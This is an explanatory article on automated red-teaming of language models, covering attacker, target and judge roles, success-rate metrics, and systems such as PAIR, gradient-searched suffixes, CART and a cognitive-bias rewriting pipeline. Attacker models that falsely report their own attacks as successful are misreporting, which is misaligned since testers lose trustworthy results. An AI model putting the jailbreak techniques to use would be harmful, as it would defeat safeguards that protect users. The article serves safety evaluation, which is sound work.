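# Role-assigned language model pipelines for generating red-team attacks

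## How language models came to test other language models

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail or break its rules. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the United States military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted it because these programs accept almost any text as input, and nobody can list in advance the inputs that will make one misbehave. People did most of the attacking at first, but language models have taken over much of it since 2022. One model writes test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third model or a simpler program decides whether each answer broke a rule. Some later systems also divide the attacker's work, so that one model call looks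 for a weakness and another rewrites a request to exploit it. The result is usually reported as the percentage of attacks that worked, and its reliability depends on how well the system writes and judges the attacks.

### Why developers attack their own models

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) use the episode in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to argue for finding such failures before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats. *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition and adds that the tester intends to draw out bad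 behaviour, which separates red teaming from ordinary use.

The behaviour under test is often refusal. Developers train most chat models to recognise harmful requests and decline them, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism. A prompt that gets round it is a jailbreak. A harmless example would be a library chatbot that must never reveal how a novel ends. It declines when a reader asks for the ending outright, but may reveal it when the reader asks for a quiz about the book with answers.

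A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request can still comply when the request is reworded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then reworded by eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime. A tester who used only plain requests would therefore have rated the safeguards against violent crime the best of any category. These percentages are rough, because the benchmark's automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe when checked against human labels. An error rate that high cannot have held across the whole benchmark, since it would have pushed both overall figures above 37%. The increase is probably more trustworthy than either percentage, though less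 so if the judge errs more often on the odd formats that jailbreaks produce.

People can red-team language models at some scale. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks from its human red-teaming effort. But skilled testers cost money, and a developer needs them again each time the model changes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual testing cannot cover the range of unusual situations a deployed model will meet. This is a stronger reason to add automated tests than to stop using human testers. Perez and colleagues compared machine-written questions with those of paid human adversaries and found that about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of the questions from their simplest automated method. The automated tests also exposed failures that the human data had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly tied to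 offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human data.

### Target, attacker, judge and success rate

The model or agent under test is the target. The attacker writes the test prompts, and the judge decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) treats these three as the foundation of any automated red-teaming system. A strategy is a general way of framing a test prompt, separate from the harm the prompt asks about. In the library example, the strategy is the quiz and the harm is the spoiled ending. A tester could use the same quiz for any novel, or try to get the same ending in other ways.

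The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. The definition is simple until one asks what "an attack" is. Suppose a tester has *N* requests and makes *K* attempts at each, and let *c<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the judge counts attempt *j* at request *i* as a success and 0 otherwise. Counting attempts gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_{ij}$$

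whereas counting requests, and crediting a request if any attempt at it succeeded, gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{request}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,c_{ij}$$

Take two library chatbots, four novels and five attempts at each ending:

| | Novel 1 | Novel 2 | Novel 3 | Novel 4 | ASR per attempt | ASR per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3/20 = 15% | 3/4 = 75% |
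| Chatbot B | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3/20 = 15% | 1/4 = 25% |

Both chatbots leaked three times in twenty, but chatbot A will reveal most endings to a reader who keeps trying, while chatbot B's leaks are confined to one. Both ways of counting are valid. The share of attempts that leak estimates how often a single try works, and the number of endings leaked at least once estimates how many secrets a persistent attacker obtains. The second measure also rises with the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, a request would succeed within *K* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, and a 5% chance per attempt would become 99% over ninety attempts. Real attempts at one request are seldom independent, so the formula indicates only the direction of the effect.

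Published studies count success for a single attack or for any of several attacks, and some report both. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) appended machine-generated suffixes to 388 harmful requests. Against Google's PaLM-2, their best single suffix succeeded on 36.1% of requests, and at least one of their suffixes succeeded on 66.0%. Even the lower figure reflects lenient scoring, because for PaLM-2 they sampled eight replies to each prompt and accepted a success in any of them.

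Other evaluation settings also affect the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and showed that changing the length of the target's output alone could shift the rate by up to 30% when a simple word-matching judge scored it. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the counting rule, number of attempts and judge used.

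### From one batch of questions to a second try

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. They used a one-line prompt to make the attacker write questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier estimated whether each answer was offensive. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%.

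In this basic version, the chatbot's answers had no effect on the next question. The team then tried three ways of learning from the results. They showed the attacker earlier questions, favouring those that had worked; they trained it further on the successful ones; and they applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, here for drawing offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but largely through repetition, as 78% of the questions shared a single word. Because these questions mostly exploited one weakness, the developers learned less from them about the variety of the chatbot's faults than they had from the basic version.

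PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, gave the attacker a second try at the same request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The attacker receives an objective and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target answers it, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge marks the exchange as a success or a failure.
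4. After a failure, the prompt, the reply and the mark go back to the attacker, which writes an assessment of its progress and a new prompt.

The standard configuration ran thirty such conversations of up to three rounds each, so a single request could take up to ninety queries. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, an open model, and 48% of the time against GPT-4. Its success rate was only 4% against Llama-2 and between 0% and 3% against two versions of Claude, which the team attributed to those models' extensive safety training.

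Much of the gap between Perez's 3.7% and PAIR's 88% comes from measuring the first per attempt and the second per request. Chao and colleagues report that successful requests against Vicuna took ten queries on average. If each of the twelve failures used all ninety of its allowed queries, the run made about 1,960 attempts for 88 successes, or roughly 4.5% per attempt. By the same arithmetic, the 48% success rate against GPT-4 is less than 1% per attempt. The two studies tested for different harms on different models, so the rough agreement between 4.5% and 3.7% is a coincidence. PAIR's real gain was finding a working prompt for most requests within a few dozen queries.

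Revising contributed less to that gain than the method's name suggests. Chao and colleagues found that attacks were most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a conversation. Longer conversations brought diminishing returns, and past fifty rounds the attacker got stuck repeating itself, so they ran many short conversations instead. Removing the attacker's written self-assessment lowered success against Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but elsewhere they report 88% for what appears to be the same full system, so the drop is hard to tell from ordinary variation between runs.

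### Requests, prompts and ways of searching

Comparing methods requires a common list of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues supplied an early one, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings for a target to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and reserves 410 for final testing so that nobody tunes an attack or a defence on them. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same topics. The benign half exposes models that refuse any request containing an alarming word. Without it, a model that refused everything would earn a perfect score. Because these lists overlap, a method's results on two of them are not independent. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its harmful behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition.

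Such a list specifies the requests but not how to phrase them. The approach that takes the least work is a fixed prompt set, a collection of finished attack prompts or templates that every target receives unchanged. Fixed sets make models easy to compare, but they do not adapt to the target, and a developer who obtains the prompts can train a model to resist them. Maple and colleagues keep theirs secret partly for this reason.

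Gradient-based search adapts differently. Zou and colleagues' method works on tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would alter the output, to pick promising substitutions. It then tests a batch of them, keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by complying, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The search needs access to the model's weights, uses around 256,000 queries per request by Chao and colleagues' count, and often produces a gibberish suffix. Some suffixes still work on models whose weights are private, as the PaLM-2 result shows.

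A developer can instead train the attacker for the job, as Perez and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this approach. The attacker succeeds too rarely against a well-defended target to learn much, and the tricks it learns against a weak one fail against other targets.

Prompted pipelines, of which PAIR is an early example, do not change any model's weights. The attacker is an ordinary language model that follows written instructions and needs only the target's replies. Its prompts are readable, so a person can inspect what went wrong. The weakness is that an ordinary model may resist writing attacks. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna fell to 69%, and Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training was partly to blame. Srivastava and colleagues address this problem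 with a rule of thumb that has exceptions, using older models to attack and newer ones to judge.

### What later systems added

PAIR's attacker kept the history of one conversation and discarded it before the next request. Later designers added memory across requests, multi-step plans, libraries of ready-made strategies, and separate roles for different parts of the work. ARMs, one of the systems in Srivastava and colleagues' review, chooses among more than ten strategies for attacking models that handle both images and text. It usually picks the strategy that has worked best so far and occasionally tries another at random.

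Yuan and colleagues automated the design of the pipeline itself. In AgenticRed, a language model writes the code for several new attack systems. Each is tested on a small set of requests, and the best joins an archive from which the model designs the next generation. The systems also keep records of prompts that failed, to avoid repeating them, and of prompts that succeeded. The best design reached 96% on HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B, while PAIR had reached 4% against the same model on a different list of requests with a different judge. The 96% is a per-request rate, and the generated systems may query the target and consult the judge repeatedly before they settle on a prompt. The improvement is surely real, but its size can't be determined by comparing the two rates.

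Srivastava and colleagues' review of the field found methods ranging from single rewritten prompts, through attacks that unfold over a conversation or hide a request in an image, to agents that use tools and carry memories between sessions. Its publication counts (376 for 2022 and 2,043 for 2024) need some caution because the search terms included words as general as "automated" and "profanity", and the results included studies of handwritten digits. The search also left out arXiv, the preprint server where much of this research first appears, although the review itself cites many preprints. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, searched arXiv and collected 38 manual exercises and 190 automated ones, keeping only work on AI red teaming with instructions they could analyse or attackers trained for the task. They divide the automated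 methods into pipelines that refine prompts, systems that split attack and optimisation between roles, and attackers with specially trained weights. They observe that nearly all such studies vary the algorithm but leave the instructions constant and unexamined.

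## What a role is and how roles form a pipeline

A role is a job that a designer gives to a model call. It is defined by the call's instructions, its input, the output it must return, and the recipient that uses that output. Changing any of these can change a test's results.

Consider an online shop with a chat assistant. The shop has told the assistant never to promise a refund date, because the customer's bank decides when the money arrives. A small system for testing this rule needs three calls:

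| Role | Instructions | Receives | Returns | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Write a customer message that might draw out a promised date | The shop's rule and the results of earlier tests | One customer message | The target |
| Target | The shop's own instructions, unchanged | The customer message | A reply | The judge |
| Judge | Decide whether the reply promises a date | The rule, the message and the reply | Pass or fail, with a reason | The test record, and the attacker in the next round |

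A pipeline is a fixed arrangement of roles in which the output of one becomes the input of another. This one is a loop because the verdict goes back to the attacker. The designer decides in advance what each call receives. By contrast, Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes newer systems in which an AI agent picks and runs the attacks itself.

A role depends partly on who receives its output. PAIR's attacker assesses its own progress before writing each new prompt. This assessment is part of the attacker's role, even though it resembles a judge's work, because only the attacker uses it. The success rate comes from a separate judge. If the experimenters had included the attacker's assessments in their results, the same text would have served as a measurement.

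What a call receives also depends on the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and keeps the conversation going. Publishing only a role's prompt therefore leaves out part of the role. The security firm Lasso ran five attacker models in two harnesses, with the same prompt, tool and targets. *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (TechTalks, 2026) reports that one harness added 7,041 characters of its own after the attacker's instructions, while the other put most of its additions into the descriptions of tools. The model Kimi K2.6 averaged 14.3 turns per attack in one harness and a single turn in the other. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that its success rate was about 24% in the harness with longer attacks and 1% in the other, because software that translated between the latter harness and the model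 kept breaking off the attack. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both, so the harness does not always matter this much.

### Personas, models and trained specialists

A persona is a description of someone the model should write as. It can be part of a role's instructions, but it doesn't specify what the model call receives, what it must return or where the result goes. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) had an attacker rewrite test prompts from the viewpoint of a political strategist, a yoga instructor and other invented people. The attacker did the same job whichever persona it used.

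Giving a model a persona can make it worse at following rules about its output. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models requests from real chat logs, with and without a persona. The persona made answers more expert in seven of the eight models, by 1 to 20 percentage points. In all eight, it lowered compliance with rules that software can check, such as a word limit or a required file format, by 17 to 30 points. Pipelines rely on such rules because a program has to read each role's output before passing it on. Ji and colleagues did not test red-team pipelines, so the loss there may be smaller or larger.

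A role is also distinct from the model that fills it. In PersonaTeaming, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, scored how well each persona suited a prompt, judged the replies and served as one of the six targets. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent by its underlying model, instructions and tools, with links that determine which agent communicates with which. It observes that most multi-agent systems use one model throughout, and shows that a single model in a single conversation can reproduce such a system by taking on each agent's instructions in turn. The single model performs about as well on coding, mathematics, question-answering and planning tasks.

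That result applies to cooperating agents that each read the whole conversation so far. In a red-team pipeline, the assistant and the judge must not see the attacker's plan. With the plan in its context, the assistant would no longer be responding only to what a customer would send, and the judge's context would reveal which verdict the attacker was working towards. One model can fill every role in the shop test, but each role needs a separate conversation.

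A developer can also train a model for one role. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an attacker makes several attempts at each harmful request, a judge scores them, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The team found that models without safety training did not automatically attack well, so willingness to write attacks is different from skill at it. During training, the attackers also tended to write the harmful answer themselves instead of a message that might draw it out, so the team added a check that scored such outputs zero. When the team trained the attacker alone, GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge, so a model trained for one role may still learn it from a single model filling the other two.

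Roles can be trained with one shared set of weights or a separate set each. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in multi-role systems trained on mathematics and code. Systems with separate weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, though some declined afterwards. Every role was rewarded when the final answer matched a known correct answer, which red-team pipelines often lack. A judge that shared the attacker's reward would do best by declaring every attack a success, which is a reason to keep it out of the attacker's training altogether.

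### When an attacker grades its own attack

Suppose the attacker in the shop test ends its conversation with a statement that it obtained a refund date, and the tester records this as a success. The attacker has then also filled the judge's role, because its output was used as the verdict. But it produced that verdict with the attacker's view of the conversation and the attacker's instructions, which are to win.

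The Lasso study measured how accurate such verdicts are. Its attackers reported 303 successes, of which 155, just over half, were false, and they missed 30 real ones. According to an engineer at the firm, a system that relied on these verdicts would have shown a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. Those percentages imply roughly 715 graded runs, fewer than the 1,000 that Lasso carried out, so some runs were evidently left out of the comparison.

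TechTalks may be too quick to attribute the error to self-preference, a tendency of language models to favour their own work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier evidence for self-preference, in which a judge chose between its own inferior answer and a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. A judge that had been favouring itself should then have stopped preferring the poor answer, but judges often still preferred it, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Much of the apparent favouritism came from judges that could not tell which answer was better.

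Lasso's attackers may have had the same difficulty, or their instructions to succeed may have biased the verdict. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and they have different fixes. If the instructions caused the errors, a fresh call to the same model with a judge's instructions might be enough. If the model cannot recognise a success, the fresh call will make many of the same mistakes, and the tester needs a better judge. In either case, the tester should not count the attacker's own claim as the result.

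### One round of CART

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a pipeline from Microsoft Research that keeps these jobs apart. The name stands for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, and the attacker goes by the name Challenger. CART works with twelve risk categories, such as invented facts, excessive refusal and agents that exceed their authority, and with twelve strategies for building a test. It also has 4,090 seed cases, which are existing test cases that the attacker can use as starting points. One round has seven steps:

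1. **Memory.** A program summarises the earlier tests: how many there were in each risk category, how many failed, how serious the failures were, and what the latest ones looked like.
2. **Choice of risk and strategy.** Another program picks a risk category and a strategy. Early rounds scan every category once. Later rounds mostly favour categories that have produced failures, and every fourth round calls for a seed case.
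3. **Seed case.** If the round calls for one, the program looks for a stored case on the chosen risk.
4. **Attacker.** The attacker receives a description of the target, the chosen risk and strategy, recent results and any seed case. It writes one test prompt, a description of the failure it expects, and its idea of a safe answer. It must also vary the setting, language, format or other features, so that the tests do not become copies of one another.
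5. **Target.** The target receives only the test prompt and answers it. If the target is an agent, it can use imitation tools, which record its actions but have no effect outside the test.
6. **Judge.** The judge receives the attacker's full output together with the target's reply. It returns pass or fail, its evidence, several ratings and a suggestion for the next test.
7. **Record.** The program calculates a risk score, saves everything and updates the memory.

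Only steps 4 to 6 call a language model, so a run of 1,000 rounds needs about 3,000 calls, plus any that the agent's tools require.

Two of these connections weaken the separation between attacker and judge. The judge reads the attacker's description of the expected failure, so the attacker helps set the standard for judging the reply. An attacker that described failures more broadly could raise the failure rate without writing better tests. The judge's verdict and comments also shape the attacker's next prompt and the program's next choice of risk.

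### Two rounds with the shop assistant

CART chooses among risk categories by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials between options whose success rates are unknown. Suppose category *r* has had *n<sub>r</sub>* tests and *f<sub>r</sub>* failures. The program draws a random number

$$\theta_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f_r+1,\; n_r-f_r+1)$$

for each category and tests the category with the largest number. The beta distribution describes which failure rates between 0 and 1 remain plausible after the results so far. With no tests, every rate is equally plausible. As tests accumulate, the distribution narrows around the observed rate. A category can therefore draw a large number because it has often failed, or because it has had so few tests that a high failure rate is still possible.

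Say the shop worries about three risks: the assistant promises a refund date, invents a shop policy, or refuses a reasonable question. The shop has already run nine tests and found one failure, in which the assistant promised a refund date. The last column gives each category's exact chance of producing the largest draw.

| Before round 1 | Tests | Failures | Distribution | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
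| Promised date | 4 | 1 | Beta(2, 4) | 45% |
| Invented policy | 4 | 0 | Beta(1, 5) | 11% |
| Needless refusal | 1 | 0 | Beta(1, 2) | 43% |

The only test for needless refusal found no failure, but needless refusal is almost as likely to be tested next as the promised date, because one test is little evidence.

In round 1, the program draws 0.41 for the promised date, 0.12 for the invented policy and 0.29 for the needless refusal, so it tests the promised date. The attacker writes a message from a customer who needs the date of a refund for a household budget. The assistant replies that the money will be there on Friday, and the judge marks the reply as a failure. The promised date now has five tests and two failures, which gives Beta(3, 4) and raises its chance of selection to 59%. The chance falls to 34% for the needless refusal and 7% for the invented policy.

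**Round 2.** The new draws are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.52, so this time the program tests needless refusal, although the promised date was the most likely pick. The attacker asks how to return a pair of shoes. The assistant explains, and the judge marks a pass. Needless refusal drops to Beta(1, 3) and a 22% chance, while the promised date rises to 70%.

The program also gives the failure in round 1 a risk score. In the experiments, severity made up 35% of this score, the breadth of the possible damage 25%, and the judge's estimate of reproducibility and its confidence 20% each. With ratings of 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and a confidence of 0.9, the refund promise scores

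$$0.35(2)+0.25(3)+0.20(4)+0.20(5\times0.9)=3.15$$

out of 5, just below the 3.2 that CART requires for its second-highest priority. The reproducibility rating is a guess from one reply, as nobody has sent the message again. The score has no effect on the draws either. Thompson sampling uses only the numbers of tests and failures, so a trivial failure attracts the search as strongly as a grave one.

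A verdict that wrongly marks a failure also draws the search toward that category. If the assistant had replied in round 1 that refunds often arrive within a week but that it could not promise a date, a correct verdict would be a pass, and the category's chance of selection would fall from 45% to 38%. A judge that considered only "within a week" would mark a failure and raise the chance to 59%. The false success would count once in the results and make the search more likely to return to the same category, where the judge might repeat the mistake.

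Whether to return to a productive category is a design choice. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among more than eight trillion combinations of instructions. It bars each exact combination once it has succeeded, so the search has to look for success among similar combinations. CART can use the same category again and relies on the attacker to vary the test.

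### What the loop found

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sends the target the seed cases unchanged. They used three collections: 76 cases drawn mostly from public catalogues of AI security risks, 760 from established benchmarks such as HarmBench, and 3,254 for agents that use tools. Claude was the attacker and Gemini the judge. CART found a higher failure rate than replay for every target that had a baseline, and the gap was widest for agents, where replay found almost no failures.

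Replay can miss a failure if the judge reads only the agent's final answer. In one case, an agent read a file that contained a hidden instruction and registered an untrustworthy tool because of it. A content filter then blocked the agent's final answer, so the answer alone would have shown nothing wrong. The judge marked a failure because it also had the record of the agent's actions, which included the registration.

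CART and replay differ in more than the wording of their tests. CART could run 1,000 tests on the collection of 76 cases and concentrate them where the target was weak, so its failure rate does not estimate how often users would encounter a failure. CART also tested for faults that many of the original cases did not address. On the benchmark collection, it found high failure rates for invented facts and excessive refusal, while plain jailbreaks were among the least frequent failures. CART did not raise every risk score. On instruction-following tests, Kimi's average was 0.17 under CART and 0.52 under replay.

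In a run of 99 rounds, the first twelve covered the twelve categories and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the remaining 87 rounds went to the two weakest categories. The loop evidently redirects its search as its designers intended. A different experiment is needed to determine whether the failures it finds reflect the target's weaknesses or the tendencies of the attacker and judge.

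### Seven attackers and seven judges

For that experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi as the target and used the 76-case collection. Each of seven models served as both attacker and judge, giving 49 pairs with one run each. Each model name refers to a specific version, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the percentage of tests the judge marked as failures.

| Attacker | Mean over seven judges | Lowest rate (judge) | Highest rate (judge) |
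|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 57.8% | 27.7% (Claude) | 77.0% (Gemini) |
| Grok | 25.8% | 12.3% (Grok) | 38.7% (GPT) |
| DeepSeek | 23.3% | 16.7% (DeepSeek) | 34.0% (GPT) |
| Kimi | 21.1% | 15.0% (Grok) | 28.8% (DeepSeek) |
| Claude | 20.6% | 9.7% (Gemini) | 27.0% (Kimi) |
| GLM | 13.3% | 9.3% (Grok, Kimi) | 21.7% (GLM) |
| Gemini | 12.7% | 8.1% (Claude) | 22.0% (Gemini) |

To compare the influence of the two roles, the team divided the variation among the 49 rates into three parts. Let *y<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate for attacker *i* with judge *j*. One can write it as

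$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij}$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the amount by which the attacker's average differs from it, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the same for the judge, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is whatever remains. Squaring these differences and adding them up over all 49 pairs gives each part's share of the variation. The attacker accounts for 73.9%, the judge for 5.6% and the remainder for 20.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of attacker is the main influence on what the search finds.

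Most of that result comes from one model. GPT's average is more than twice that of the next attacker, and squaring gives such a distance great weight. A recalculation from the published rates without the GPT attacker gives a different division:

| | Attacker | Judge | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven attackers | 73.9% | 5.6% | 20.5% |
| Without the GPT attacker | 40.2% | 21.8% | 38.0% |

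There is no good reason to discard GPT's result, since GPT found more failures than any other attacker under all seven judges. However, the recalculation shows that the 73.9% reflects GPT's exceptional performance more than it describes attackers in general. Among the other six, the attacker still matters more than the judge, but by less than two to one, compared with thirteen to one when GPT is included.

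The judge's small share also hides how much a judge can matter in a particular pair. With the GPT attacker, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77.0% when Gemini did. That 49-point gap is larger than the gap between any two attackers' averages. But Gemini also recorded the lowest rate of all for the Claude attacker, 9.7%. A judge that is severe with one attacker and lenient with another has an average near the middle, and the calculation assigns the difference to the remainder.

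Such swings could have several causes. The judges may have disagreed about similar replies, or early verdicts may have steered one run towards a weak category and another away from it. The attacker's descriptions of the expected failure may also have persuaded some judges more than others. The experiment does not separate these causes, because each pair produced its own adaptive tests and no two judges marked the same ones.

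With one run per pair, the remainder also includes luck. If every run had about 285 tests, as those with the GPT attacker did, chance variation in which tests failed would explain less than a tenth of the remainder. But an adaptive run can take a different path after one early success, and only repeated runs would show how much that adds. Zhang and colleagues report that the failure rates for the GPT attacker settled as testing went on, with the average moving only from 57.73% after 225 tests to 57.83% after 285. This is little evidence that a second run would reach the same figure, because any running average settles as tests accumulate. By that point, fifteen new tests make up about 5% of the total, so even a batch with a failure rate 20 points above the average would move it by only one point.

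The matrix also affects how to read CART's other results. The main experiments used Claude as attacker and Gemini as judge, which gave a failure rate of 9.7% for Kimi. Replacing Claude with GPT, with the same judge and seed cases, gave 77.0%. Neither figure is Kimi's general failure rate. A tester can use such rates to compare targets if the attacker and judge stay the same, but the ranking may still depend on which pair is used. That can't be determined from this experiment because it had only one target.

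Seven of the 49 pairs used the same model as attacker and judge, which bears on the question that Lasso's results left open. If models favoured their own attacks, these pairs should have reported more failures than the rest, but they averaged 23.1%, against 25.3% for the other 42. Gemini and GLM recorded their highest rates as attackers when they also judged, while Grok and DeepSeek recorded their lowest. This suggests that Lasso's inflated claims came more from letting the attacker grade within its own conversation than from using one model for both jobs, though without known correct answers it doesn't prove that the same-model verdicts were accurate. There is therefore a strong case for giving the attacker and judge separate instructions and inputs. The reason to use a different model as well is that a model may overlook the same things as a judge that it overlooked as an attacker.

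### Six reviewers of the same verdicts

Zhang and colleagues tested the verdicts by giving every judge the same evidence. When seven models judged Kimi's replies to the unchanged seed cases, they reported failure rates between 0% and 5.5%. The rates were close, but nearly all the replies were safe, which left little room for disagreement.

A larger audit covered the run in which Kimi was attacker, target and judge. Six other models each reviewed all 282 verdicts. They agreed with Kimi's pass or fail decision in 98.9% of the 1,692 reviews, and in 97.5% they also accepted its reasoning and ratings.

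Raw agreement flatters when one verdict is much more common than the other. In this run, 17.5% of the tests were failures and 82.5% were passes. A reviewer that marked everything as a pass without reading it would have agreed with Kimi 82.5% of the time. Two judges that guessed at random, each with this share of passes, would agree in 0.825² + 0.175², or about 71%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes such chance agreement:

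$$\kappa=\frac{0.989-0.711}{1-0.711}\approx0.96$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the result is still very high if the reviewers passed about the same share of tests as Kimi. Even if all of the roughly 19 disagreements were over tests that Kimi had marked as failures, the reviewers would still have upheld about 94% of those verdicts. The imbalance between passes and failures makes 98.9% look somewhat better than it is, but it cannot alone explain the agreement.

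A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw Kimi's verdict. Zhang and colleagues write that the reviewers saw it after making their own assessment, but the published prompt contains the test, the reply and Kimi's full judgment in one message, and asks for the independent verdict and the audit in one answer. Seeing Kimi's verdict first may have biased the reviewers towards it. The team could easily have withheld it until the reviewers had answered, and recommends blinded review for future work.

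The reviewers may also share errors with Kimi and with one another. Different companies train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods, so an answer that misleads one model may well mislead another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

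Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, then

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Six reviewers with the same correlation would be equivalent to about two. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar overlap in the labelling of shop products, where 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more alike within one family of models (a correlation of 0.53) than between families (0.34), so a reviewer from another developer adds more than a second one from the same developer. Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so red-team verdicts may be easier. But 13 of the roughly 19 disagreements in CART's audit concerned invented facts, where a reviewer has to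 know what is true, and six models could agree on a wrong answer to such questions.

The audit's 1,692 reviews all come from one of the 49 pairs, with a failure rate of 17.5%. They leave out the GPT attacker's tests, where the judges' rates differed by up to 49 points and where a reader most needs to know which judge was right. If all seven judges marked the same set of those tests, along with people who had not seen the verdicts, the results would show how much of the gap came from judging and how much from differences in how the runs unfolded.

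Some tests don't have to rely on a model's judgment. Lasso's engineer recommends planting a secret in the target and checking whether it appears verbatim in the reply. CART does something similar for agents. If its imitation tools record a forbidden action, the judge must mark a failure. Such a check shares no blind spots with the attacker, but it finds only what its designer specified. In the shop test, a program that searched the replies for dates would catch "you will have it by 14 March" but miss "you will have it before your birthday". It would also wrongly flag an assistant that declined to promise 14 March.

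## A pipeline that finds biases, rewrites requests and combines them

CART's attacker receives a strategy and has to work out how to apply it. CognitiveAttack, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, divides this work among several roles and takes all its strategies from the study of human error. Cognitive biases, which psychologists first described in people, are systematic departures from sound judgment, not social prejudices. Anchoring, a common one, makes a shopper who has just seen a crossed-out price of $80 more likely to think $50 is cheap.

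*Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether requests that draw on these biases get past language models' safeguards. The attacks succeeded 60.1% of the time on average across 30 models, compared with 31.6% for the strongest earlier method that needs no access to a model's weights. The team used the roles to write training examples for a single attacker, and most of the success came from that training rather than from the roles themselves.

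### Three roles and 154 biases

The biases come from a taxonomy that Dimara and colleagues drew up in 2018 for research on data visualisation. Three sets of instructions turn a general-purpose language model into a detector and two kinds of rewriter:

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | A sentence | The biases it finds there, with a short reason for each |
| Single-bias rewriter | A request, and the name and description of one bias | The rewritten request and nothing else |
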